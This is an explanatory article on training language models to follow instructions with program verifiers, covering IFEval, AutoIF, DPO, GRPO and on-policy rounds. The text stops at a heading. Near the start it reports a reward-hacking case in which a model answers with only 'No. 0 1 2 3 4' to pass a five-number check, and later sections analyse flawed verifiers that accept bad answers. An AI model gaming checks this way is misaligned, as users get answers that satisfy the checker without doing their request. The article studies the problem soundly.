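# On-policy iterative training of instruction following with verifiable rewards

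## What does it mean to train instruction following with a verifier?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks in the way the user asks for it. Some instructions set precise conditions on the answer, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a fixed number of bullet points. A short program can check many of these conditions, and since 2024 developers have used such programs to train models as well as to test them. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. In the on-policy iterative form, the newly trained model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, with each cycle called a round.

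### The request and the constraint

Take this prompt:

> Explain how photosynthesis works. Include exactly five numbers in the response.

The explanation of photosynthesis is the request, the task the user wants done. The five numbers are a verifiable constraint, a condition on the answer that a program can check. The constraint's wording comes from IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. A simple check for it might look like this:

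```python
import re

def exactly_five_numbers(answer):
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d+(?:\.\d+)?", answer)
    return len(numbers) == 5
```

The function counts the runs of digits in the answer. It is a verifier, which means it accepts or rejects each answer, always returns the same result for the same text, and takes almost no compute.

The function is also cruder than it looks, because it counts numbers in chemical formulas as if they were quantities. Suppose an explanation writes carbon dioxide as CO2, water as H2O and glucose as C6H12O6, once each, and contains no other digits. The function finds 2, 2, 6, 12 and 6, and accepts the text. If the same explanation also included five real quantities, the function would reject it. A program that handled digits more carefully could fix this, but it still wouldn't check whether the text explains photosynthesis, because nothing in the program refers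 to the request.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, a request with the five-number constraint attached. The whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and it passed. Without the constraint, the model had answered the same request with a proper explanation. The constrained reply is a false positive, an answer that the verifier accepts although it does not do what the user asked.

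Yoon and colleagues therefore measure two things separately. Constraint satisfaction is how often answers meet the stated constraints, according to the verifier. Response quality is how well an answer fulfils the request, and they have other language models rate it from 1 to 10. The usual training reward covers only constraint satisfaction. For an answer $y$ and constraints $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it is the share of constraints that the answer meets:

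$$r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)$$

Each $v_i$ is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it does not. The request does not appear in the formula.

### How IFEval keeps score

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google and Yale, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of this skill. Human graders were slow and expensive, and language models used as graders have their own biases and make mistakes, so IFEval uses only constraints that a simple program can check. Its 25 templates include "no commas", "all lowercase", a minimum word count and output in JSON, a standard data format.

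Their 541 prompts began as ordinary requests with one to three randomly chosen constraints added at the end. Random choice produces some impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had the remaining prompts rephrased for variety, and they checked each one by hand.

IFEval has a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring runs the program on the answer as the model wrote it, so trivial formatting can cause a failure. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks used for bold break the match. Loose scoring runs the program on eight versions of the answer and accepts the answer if any version passes. The versions are the untouched answer and the results of three edits, applied alone and in every combination: removing the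 asterisks, removing the first line ("Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line ("Hope it helps."). Zhou and colleagues point out that loose scoring can wrongly accept an answer, such as one that exceeds a word limit but meets it once the first line is removed. They treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Separately, accuracy can be counted per constraint or per prompt. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the model meets ("instruction" here means a single constraint). Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it meets all of them. Suppose one prompt has one constraint, another has three, and the model misses one of the three. Its instruction-level accuracy is 75% (three of four constraints) and its prompt-level accuracy is 50% (one of two prompts).

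IFEval gives four scores for one set of answers. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the strict prompt level and 85.4% at the loose instruction level. That gap is larger than many of the improvements that training papers report, so two IFEval scores are comparable only if they use the same variant.

### Three ways to train on verdicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $q$, where $q$ includes both the request and the constraints. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$. Suppose the policy has written eight answers to the photosynthesis prompt and the verifier has accepted two.

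The simplest thing to do is to discard the six failures and train on the two successes. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it minimises

$$L = -\sum_{y \text{ accepted}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$$

The loss falls as the accepted answers become more probable. Rejected answers don't affect the loss, so the model gets no direct signal about what was wrong with them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does use the failures. They designed it for pairs of answers that people had compared, but a verifier can supply the pairs just as well: one accepted answer $y_w$ and one rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. The loss for a pair is

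$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when this ratio rises for the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the most weight in the update.

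The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note the related weakness that no theorem establishes how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses all eight answers at once. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each answer gets an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

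$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With two successes in eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the accepted answers and lowers it in the rejected ones, in proportion to these advantages, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from any one token. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If only one answer had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

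If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward signal. DPO has the same limit, since it needs at least one passing and one failing answer to form a pair.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

The reference model also appears in reinforcement learning with a verifier, where it keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The full objective is

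$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(c, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The factor β sets how strongly this distance is penalized. If the reference model gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the policy now gives it once in ten, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward for that answer by 0.46, nearly half the reward for a pass. With β at 0.001, the reduction is only about 0.0046.

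Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. The first reason seems not to apply to a program that counts digits, which counts equally well everywhere. But there is another reason, visible in the exact solution of the objective, which Rafailov and colleagues also give:

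$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, \exp\!\big(r(c, y)/\beta\big)$$

With a single constraint, the reward is 1 or 0, so the exponential multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. A full explanation with five numbers and a bare "0 1 2 3 4" therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, and any preference for the explanation comes entirely from that model. If β is zero, both score equally under the objective. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the reference model when the verifier checks half of the prompt.

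There is less agreement on how strong the penalty should be. In *Tülu 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried a range of values for β. Lower values let the policy move further from its starting point, and its average score across many benchmarks typically fell. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that solve mathematics with tools, omits the penalty so that the policy explores more. Pyatkin and colleagues also omit it, by setting β to zero, when they start from a base model, which has had no training as an assistant.

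### Where the answers come from

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current policy, while offline data were sampled earlier or from other models. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, set by the number of training steps between updates of the copy of the model that generates answers. At an interval of 1, every batch comes from the latest policy. At an infinite interval, the generating copy never changes and training is fully offline. They also test intervals of 5, 10 and 100 steps. Iterative training usually has a long interval, because the policy trains on a whole dataset before it generates a new set of answers and trains again.

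How often the training answers are refreshed from the current model is largely independent of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with a dataset collected before training starts, but a developer could use the same formula and refresh the pairs at every step. *DeepSeekMath* likewise compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning on answers from the starting model with the same procedure on answers from the current one. The exception is GRPO, which is usually on-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues keep it that way because the theory for training it on answers from older versions of the model is unclear.

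"On-policy" training is often only approximately on-policy. Lambert and colleagues generated answers and trained at the same time to keep their processors busy, and each update used the second-latest batch of answers.

### A short history

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique that draws samples and keeps those that pass a test. Expert iteration, a term from research on game-playing programs, adds a training loop. A search procedure finds better moves than the policy would choose on its own, the policy learns to imitate them, and the search starts again from the stronger policy. With language models, drawing many answers and filtering them can replace the search. Zelikman and colleagues applied this to reasoning in 2022, and Lambert and colleagues count that work among the forerunners of their own.

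In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team applied the approach to instruction following. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2024) introduced AutoIF, a method in which language models write both the constraints and the code that checks them. The team used accepted answers for fine-tuning and pairs of accepted and rejected answers for DPO, both offline and with newly generated answers. They also used AutoIF to train the released Qwen2-Instruct models.

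*Tülu 3* followed in November 2024 and named the reinforcement-learning version "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Lambert and colleagues kept the existing method for learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. About half of their roughly 30,000 prompts had IFEval-style constraints, and the rest were math problems. They trained with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4 for their 8-billion-parameter model and from 82.6 to 83.2 for the 70-billion model. *STAIF* (2026), a later training method, calls these gains modest, which is fair, especially since the training constraints came from IFEval's own list.

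The two lines of work have since merged. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open training recipe, has a separate reinforcement-learning stage for instruction following. In that stage, a stronger model writes a Python check for each constraint, much as in AutoIF.

Generating new answers in every round takes a lot of computing time, and a developer could instead collect one large set of accepted answers and reuse it. Why should the model learn more from its own latest answers? A second question is what happens to a model that trains against the same check again and again. The verifier usually stays fixed while the model changes, so a check that accepts "0 1 2 3 4" in the first round will still accept it in the tenth.

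## How does one round work, and what changes in the next?

The model writes new answers in each round, but the prompts and the verifier usually stay the same. AutoIF, the Qwen team's 2024 method, is the standard example. Language models do almost all the work in AutoIF, including writing the verifier, and most of that work happens once, before the first round.

### How AutoIF builds its prompts and verifier

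Dong and colleagues began by writing 36 constraints by hand, such as "Use no words containing the letter 'E'" and "Write the response in Morse code". A supervising model, usually Qwen2-72B or Llama 3 70B, then rewrote each one 100 times, producing up to 3,600 new constraints before duplicates were removed. They prompted the model for constraints that a Python function can easily check. Not all of the original 36 meet that standard. For example, it is hard to see how a short program would check "Answer with a sequence of puns".

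For every constraint, the supervising model wrote several verification functions, each with three test cases (sample answers labelled with the verdict the function should return). Any of the functions or test cases could be wrong, so Dong and colleagues checked them against each other by running all the functions for a constraint on all its test cases. They kept a function if it compiled and gave the expected verdict on more than half of the cases, and they kept a test case if more than half of the functions gave its expected verdict. They kept a constraint if it still had at least one function and one test case.

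Functions and tests can also agree with each other without matching the constraint. To catch this, the supervising model translated each function back into an instruction, and a small classifier judged whether one of the two instructions, original and translated, implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Dong and colleagues dropped only the contradictions, about 15%, so a function that checks only half of a constraint can get through. For example, "Write a five-line verse that rhymes" implies "write five lines", so a function that only counts lines should pass this filter.

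Dong and colleagues then paired each surviving constraint with 16 random user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. The supervising model wrote eight answers to each combined prompt, and they kept the answers that passed more than half of the functions. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit. The supervising model therefore rated how well each answer fulfilled the request, on a scale up to 10, and they discarded answers that scored below 8.

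This rating is the only step in AutoIF that takes the request into account. AutoIF applies it to the supervising model's answers before the loop starts, but not to the answers the trained model later writes for itself.

The process discards most of what it generates:

| Supervising model | Samples before filtering | Share passing the quality rating | Fine-tuning examples | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
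| Llama 3 70B | 85,000 | 26% | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Qwen2-72B | 123,000 | 28% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| GPT-4 | 210,000 | 34% | 25,000 | 15,000 |

The three models rank in the same order on a Python programming test (70.4, 73.9 and 87.5). Dong and colleagues infer that a model that programs better produces better training data. This is plausible, since the model has to write the functions, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways is weak evidence.

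### What the filters are worth

To measure each filter's effect, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on data from Qwen2-72B, leaving out one filter at a time. The IFEval scores below use loose scoring and count each constraint separately. FollowBench has more open-ended constraints, and a strong language model has to judge many of them.

| Version | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| All filters | 57.9 | 56.6 |
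| Without back-translation | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Without the quality rating | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| Without the cross-check of functions and tests | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Without any filter | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2-7B before training | 53.4 | 52.3 |

Removing the cross-check lowers the IFEval score by 3.0 points, the most of any single filter. Removing every filter lowers it by 3.8 of the 4.5 points that training had gained, so unfiltered data help very little on this test. The three separate losses add up to 7.1 points, nearly twice the loss from removing all the filters together, apparently because the filters catch many of the same bad samples. This is evidence against Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the filters reinforce each other.

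Using a better supervising model, GPT-4, helped more than any filter and brought the same 7-billion-parameter model to 69.4 on IFEval. GPT-4 also wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, and it wrote more of them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better verification functions.

### Functions can agree and still be wrong

A majority vote removes a mistake that only one function makes, but not one that most of the functions share.

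For example, the supervising model might write five functions to check the constraint "include exactly five numbers". Four count every run of digits, and the fifth correctly skips chemical formulas. One test case is the text "6 CO2 and 6 H2O make 1 sugar", with the expected verdict "true". The text contains three numbers but five runs of digits, so four functions return "true" and the correct function fails the test case. The test case survives with 80% agreement. If half of the test cases are like this one, the filter discards the only correct function.

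The printed examples from AutoIF contain mistakes of this kind. One function should check for "under 50 characters" but accepts exactly 50, and another should check for "under twenty words" but accepts exactly 20. An error of one word hardly matters for training, but the model made the same mistake in both functions.

A third example is worse. The constraint asks for a five-line verse that rhymes AABBA, and after counting the lines the function does, in effect, this:

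```python
last = [line[-1] for line in lines]
return last[0] == last[1] == last[2] != last[3] == last[4]
```

The function checks whether the last characters of the lines follow the pattern AAABB. In a poem, those characters are usually punctuation marks. The poem printed beside the function is about decision trees, and its lines end in "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course". It passes because the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops. A correct AABBA verse would fail unless its punctuation followed AAABB. According to Dong and colleagues, more than 80% of the functions accept each printed answer, so either this was the only function left for the constraint, or nearly all the others accepted the poem too.

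Verifiers can also reject correct responses. For a constraint that asks for words common in weather forecasts, one printed function accepts only words from a list of 15. The list doesn't include "skies", so the function would reject the sample forecast printed next to it, which uses that word.

Research on software testing suggests that such agreement is common. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming tasks. They excluded the easy cases, which failed more than half of the reference tests, and had models write new tests for the rest. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

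AutoIF prompts the model to write the function and then three test cases in a single reply. This is the riskier order because the model writes the tests with its own code in view. Running the tests against functions from other replies should catch some of the resulting errors, but it won't catch a misreading that recurs in every reply. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that code and tests can share a misreading even when separate agents write them, because both agents use the same underlying model, with the same training data and habits.

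Tests built around the errors language models make may also miss other kinds of errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. These rates don't carry over directly to constraint checks, because most are much simpler than these programs, though some, such as the rhyme function, are more complex than the rest.

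### The loop

Before the rounds begin, Dong and colleagues fine-tune the target model on the accepted answers. In each round, the model writes K answers to each prompt at temperature 0.8. Temperature controls how much the sampling varies. At 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower values favour the likelier words.

Each answer's score is the share of the constraint's functions that accept it. An answer that scores above 0.5 can be the chosen answer in a DPO pair, an answer that scores exactly 0 can be the rejected one, and the rest are unused. With four functions, for example, an answer that three accept can be chosen, while an answer that one or two accept is unused. Rejected answers are fairly reliable negative examples because every function has to reject them. But if one function accepts everything, no answer can score 0, so the prompt produces no pairs.

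In pseudocode, with one pair per prompt for simplicity:

```python
prompts, functions = build_and_filter()      # once
policy = fine_tune(base_model, accepted_answers)
reference = policy

for round in range(N):
    pairs = []
    for p in prompts:
        answers = sample(policy, p, n=K, temperature=0.8)
        score = {a: mean(f(a) for f in functions[p]) for a in answers}
        good = [a for a in answers if score[a] > 0.5]
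        bad = [a for a in answers if score[a] == 0]
        if good and bad:
            pairs.append((p, choice(good), choice(bad)))
    policy = train_dpo(policy, reference, pairs)
```

Dong and colleagues set K to 8 when the supervising model writes the answers, but they give no separate value for the loop. They label the loop "×N Iterations" in their diagram and don't give N in the paper or its appendix. We therefore don't know how many rounds they ran to find that new answers beat offline ones.

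The next round differs from the last in these ways:

| Part of the loop | In the next round |
|---|---|
| Policy | The newly trained model |
| Answers | New, from that model |
| Scores and pairs | New, from those answers |
| Requests and constraints | Unchanged |
| Verification functions | Unchanged |
| Reference model | Unchanged or replaced, as the developer chooses |

The choice in the last row matters more than it may seem. For their offline DPO, Dong and colleagues keep the fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, and the pseudocode does the same. A developer could instead make each round's final model the reference for the next. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows the difference. With a fixed reference, every round aims at the same distribution, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. With a new reference each time, the factors multiply. If each of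 $T$ rounds reached its optimum, the result would be

$$\pi_T(y \mid q) \propto \pi_0(y \mid q)\, \exp\!\big(T\, r(c, y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the first round. This is the solution for a single run with the penalty strength divided by $T$. With one constraint and β at 0.3, one round multiplies the odds of a passing answer by about 28. Three rounds multiply them by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of these optima, but a penalty that looks moderate in each round can still be weak over the whole run.

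### A round at every training step

GRPO with a verifier runs the same loop in much smaller rounds, each with one batch of prompts and one update. Pyatkin and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt and train for about 2,000 steps, or about 2,000 rounds if each step counts as a round. This takes around a day on eight GPUs.

```python
for step in range(2000):
    batch = next_batch(prompts)
    answers, advantages = {}, {}
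    for p in batch:
        answers[p] = sample(policy, p, n=16, temperature=1.0)
        r = array([reward(p, a) for a in answers[p]])
        advantages[p] = (r - r.mean()) / (r.std() + 1e-6)
    policy = grpo_update(policy, answers, advantages)
```

GRPO doesn't form pairs, so all 16 answers can contribute. It also uses different prompts in the next step, and a given prompt may not return until the next pass through the dataset, if there is one. In AutoIF's loop, the new model answers the same prompts as the old one, so a developer can compare the two directly.

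Pyatkin and colleagues also keep the prompts and the verifier fixed, as in AutoIF, but built them differently. They took requests from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and added constraints from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, usually producing 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. People wrote the new constraints and curated the functions that check them. People also make mistakes, but their involvement avoids relying on one model's interpretation of a constraint for both the verifier's functions and their tests.

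To avoid impossible combinations, Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of constraints that conflict with each other. It doesn't list constraints that conflict with the request, so it would not exclude the two-word news article, which AutoIF's quality rating would probably remove.

### Partial credit or all or nothing

Many of these prompts have several constraints, so the verifier's verdicts have to be combined into one reward. Pyatkin and colleagues add them up:

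$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \cdot m_i \cdot w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the verifier's reward for constraint $i$, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ let a developer make some constraints count more than others. If every multiplier is 1 and every weight is $1/n$, the sum is the share of constraints met, which is the reward formula in the previous section. If the weights are 1 instead, the sum is the number of constraints met. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common factor, so the two versions are equivalent and only the relative weights matter.

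For conversations in which the user changes the constraints, *When Instructions Change* (2026) sets the reward to the weighted share of current constraints that the answer meets, minus a penalty for following withdrawn ones. Without the penalty, a model that kept following a withdrawn constraint could still get the full reward.

A sum gives partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which applies the idea to checklists that a language model writes and judges, has the example of an answer that meets two of three requirements and earns 2/3. The alternative is a strict reward, which is 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise:

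$$R_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Some methods mix the two. *VerIF* (2025) checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a language model, and gives one all-or-nothing verdict for each type.

Strict rewards are often zero. When Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints, even the best model met every constraint only 26% of the time. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. If a model fully succeeds on a hard prompt once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 answers contains a success only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, every strict reward is zero, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Partial credit would still give the better failed answers higher rewards than the worse ones.

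That seems to settle the matter in favour of partial credit, but partial credit has a cost of its own. Imagine a prompt with an easy constraint and a hard one, and a group of eight answers. One answer meets both constraints, four meet only the easy one, and three meet neither. The GRPO advantages are:

| Answer | Number | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
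| Meets both | 1 | +1.89 | +2.65 |
| Meets only the easy one | 4 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Meets neither | 3 | −1.13 | −0.38 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the half-right answers. Each of the four has a small advantage, but together their advantages add up to 1.51, not much less than that of the one fully correct answer. As half-right answers become more common, fully correct ones may become too rare to catch up. With the strict reward, training makes half-right answers less likely.

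In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. The policy can stay near answers with middling reward for an arbitrarily long time if those answers start out likelier than the best one. They then tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with pairs of IFBench constraints. Every prompt in a dataset had the same pair, and GRPO used either a reward of 0.5 points per constraint or a strict reward. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, training with partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while training with the strict reward could teach it both. When the model initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

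For some pairs with a large initial difference, however, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the strict reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work on models that almost never succeeded fully at the start. For these models, starting with partial credit and switching to the strict reward later worked better than using the strict reward throughout. This fits the arithmetic above, in which partial credit is most useful while most groups contain no full successes, and most harmful once full successes appear but are still outnumbered. The right reward therefore depends on what the current model can do, which changes from round to round, but most published recipes keep both the reward formula and the verifier fixed.

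### When one verifier does every job

In AutoIF, the functions that filter the training data also score the answers in the training loop. *VISA*, published by the phone maker vivo (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, August 2026), takes this further. It produces training data for models that follow instructions about images. A language model looks at an image, picks constraints that suit it, and writes an instruction and an answer. Code checks constraints such as word counts, and a judging model checks those that depend on meaning or on the image. If the answer fails, the system tries up to three times to repair it. About 35% of the accepted samples needed at least one repair.

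VISA changes the parts that AutoIF keeps fixed. It started with 76 types of constraint and added 234 more, each with its own verifier, over 126 passes of data construction. It also has the target model answer the accepted prompts, records which constraints the model fails, and uses those constraints more often in later passes. Training comes after data construction. In the reinforcement-learning version, the verifiers used to accept and repair the data also supply the reward, which is the share of constraints met.

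The design needs no separate reward model, but an error in the verifier can affect training twice. If VISA used the rhyme function from AutoIF, fine-tuning would teach the model from verses whose punctuation fits the pattern, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for writing more of them. The repair step could make this worse, since it keeps changing a failed answer until the verifier accepts it. If a broken check rejected good answers, its constraint would look difficult, and VISA would produce more prompts with that constraint.

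It is uncertain how often such errors occur. Zeng and colleagues had people review some of the judging model's verdicts, and the reviewers agreed with about 95% of them. Samples have about five constraints on average, so if the judging model checked all five and its errors were independent, about 23% of samples would contain at least one wrong verdict. The true share is probably lower because code checks many of the constraints, but the review did not cover the code.

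On MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following with images, VISA raised the score of its target model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 60.8 to 63.9 with fine-tuning and to 64.9 with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning version did no better than the fine-tuned one on the 300 prompts about constraints (66.9 against 67.2). Its advantage came from the 100 prompts that test whether the model understands the image, where it got 59 right and the fine-tuned version got 54.

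These scores come from a separate benchmark with its own scoring protocol, so an error in one of VISA's verifiers wouldn't automatically raise them. *When Instructions Change* also separates training from evaluation, by implementing its verifiers once for each, so that rewards and test scores don't share the same errors. A faulty training verifier would still reward bad answers, but the problem would be more likely to show up in the test scores.

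## Why do fresh answers expose what the model still gets wrong?

DPO and GRPO learn from a prompt only if its group of answers is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure. Many groups are not mixed, and in their math experiments Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the samples in each batch. Which groups are mixed depends on what the current model can do, so it changes as the model improves.

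### Training effort moves by itself

Let $p$ be the pass rate for a prompt and $K$ the number of answers the model writes. If the answers are independent, they all pass with probability $p^K$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

*PATS* (2026), a paper on giving agents hints during training, proves that a group of answers is most likely to be mixed, with some passing and some failing, when the pass rate is $1/2$. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with eight answers per group, at least half of the groups are still mixed at any pass rate from about 0.08 to 0.92.

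In this invented example, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. Half of the prompts have constraint A, "use no commas", and half have B, "include exactly five numbers". The model starts with a pass rate of 0.5 on A and 0.05 on B. One round of training raises these rates to 0.95 and 0.20.

| | Mixed groups for A | Mixed groups for B | B's share of all mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 99% | 34% | 25% |
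| After the round | 34% | 83% | 71% |

Most of the training signal now comes from B, although nobody changed the prompts or the verifier. Even if B had stayed at 0.05, its share would have risen to half, because failures on A became rare. A developer who reused the answers from before the round would still train mostly on A.

Counting mixed groups treats one pass in eight the same as four in eight. *PATS* also gives the expected variance of the rewards in a group, $\frac{K-1}{K}p(1-p)$, which is larger when passes and failures are more balanced. By this measure, B's share rises from 16% to 77%. For GRPO, the effect on training lies somewhere between the two measures, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the difference between balanced and lopsided groups.

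Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, observed such a shift in real training runs. They used GRPO to train small language models on multiplication, mixing numbers of several lengths in every batch. When the lengths were close together, each longer length began to improve soon after the one before it. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because no schedule ordered the problems from easy to hard. Their result also depends on transfer, since practice on shorter numbers made the longer ones solvable. Two unrelated constraints might not help each other, but the share of mixed groups would still shift.

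Measuring every pass rate once and then choosing prompts near 0.5 doesn't give the same benefit as using fresh answers. Duncun and colleagues explain why old measurements mislead. At a true pass rate of 0.05, a group of eight answers contains no passes 66% of the time, so the recorded rate is often 0. When it is, the next group's pass rate will average 0.05, and the model will appear to improve even if it hasn't changed. Similarly, a recorded rate of 1 can make an unchanged model appear to get worse.

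They instead keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate and choose prompts near the pass rates where recent groups were mixed. On six math benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.6, against 47.2 for a version that always aimed for a pass rate of 0.5 and 45.2 for ordinary GRPO. The 0.5 version was slightly better on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. All the methods used fresh answers and differed in how they chose prompts, so these experiments support the explanation only indirectly.

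### Old answers correct old mistakes

Fresh answers also matter within a single constraint because the model's mistakes change. Suppose at first 5% of answers to the photosynthesis prompt contain exactly five numbers, 90% contain too many and 5% too few. Nearly all the rejected answers in the first set of DPO pairs have too many numbers, so training teaches the model to use fewer.

After the round, perhaps 20% of answers pass, 20% have too many numbers and 60% have too few. The old pairs still favour fewer numbers, but most of the failing answers now need more. New pairs would mostly contrast five numbers with three or four.

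The old pairs also lose their influence. A pair's weight in the DPO update depends on the difference between the two terms in the loss. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the difference is 0, and about 0.05 once the difference reaches 3. Training longer on the same pairs therefore produces many small updates for mistakes that the model has largely stopped making.

Robotics researchers knew of this problem well before language models. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learns from and the situations it later meets, and a system that imitates an expert creates this difference through its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations the expert has visited. A mistake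 can lead the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it makes more mistakes. The total over $T$ steps can therefore grow as $T^2\epsilon$, whereas it would be about $T\epsilon$ if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 10.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first imitates the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reaches. The learner trains on the old and new data together. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations the learner's own behaviour produces. The expected number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to $T$ under suitable conditions, including an expert that can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and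 on Super Mario Bros., among other tasks.

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. If the model learns from a stronger model's answers, it may never see an explanation that uses four numbers in its first paragraph when the instruction allows only five in total. Its own answers include such openings, and some of those answers still pass the check.

A verifier provides much less information than DAgger's expert. The expert gives the right action at every step, while the verifier only accepts or rejects the finished answer. If the model never recovers from a bad opening, fresh answers show that the opening leads to failure but not how to continue from it. DAgger's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to RLVR. DAgger also keeps its old data, which could reduce forgetting, whereas GRPO normally discards each batch after training on it.

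In preference training, pairs collected in advance can cause distribution shift and reinforce bad habits of the model that wrote them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Tajwar and colleagues on this concern.

### What an ideal round would do

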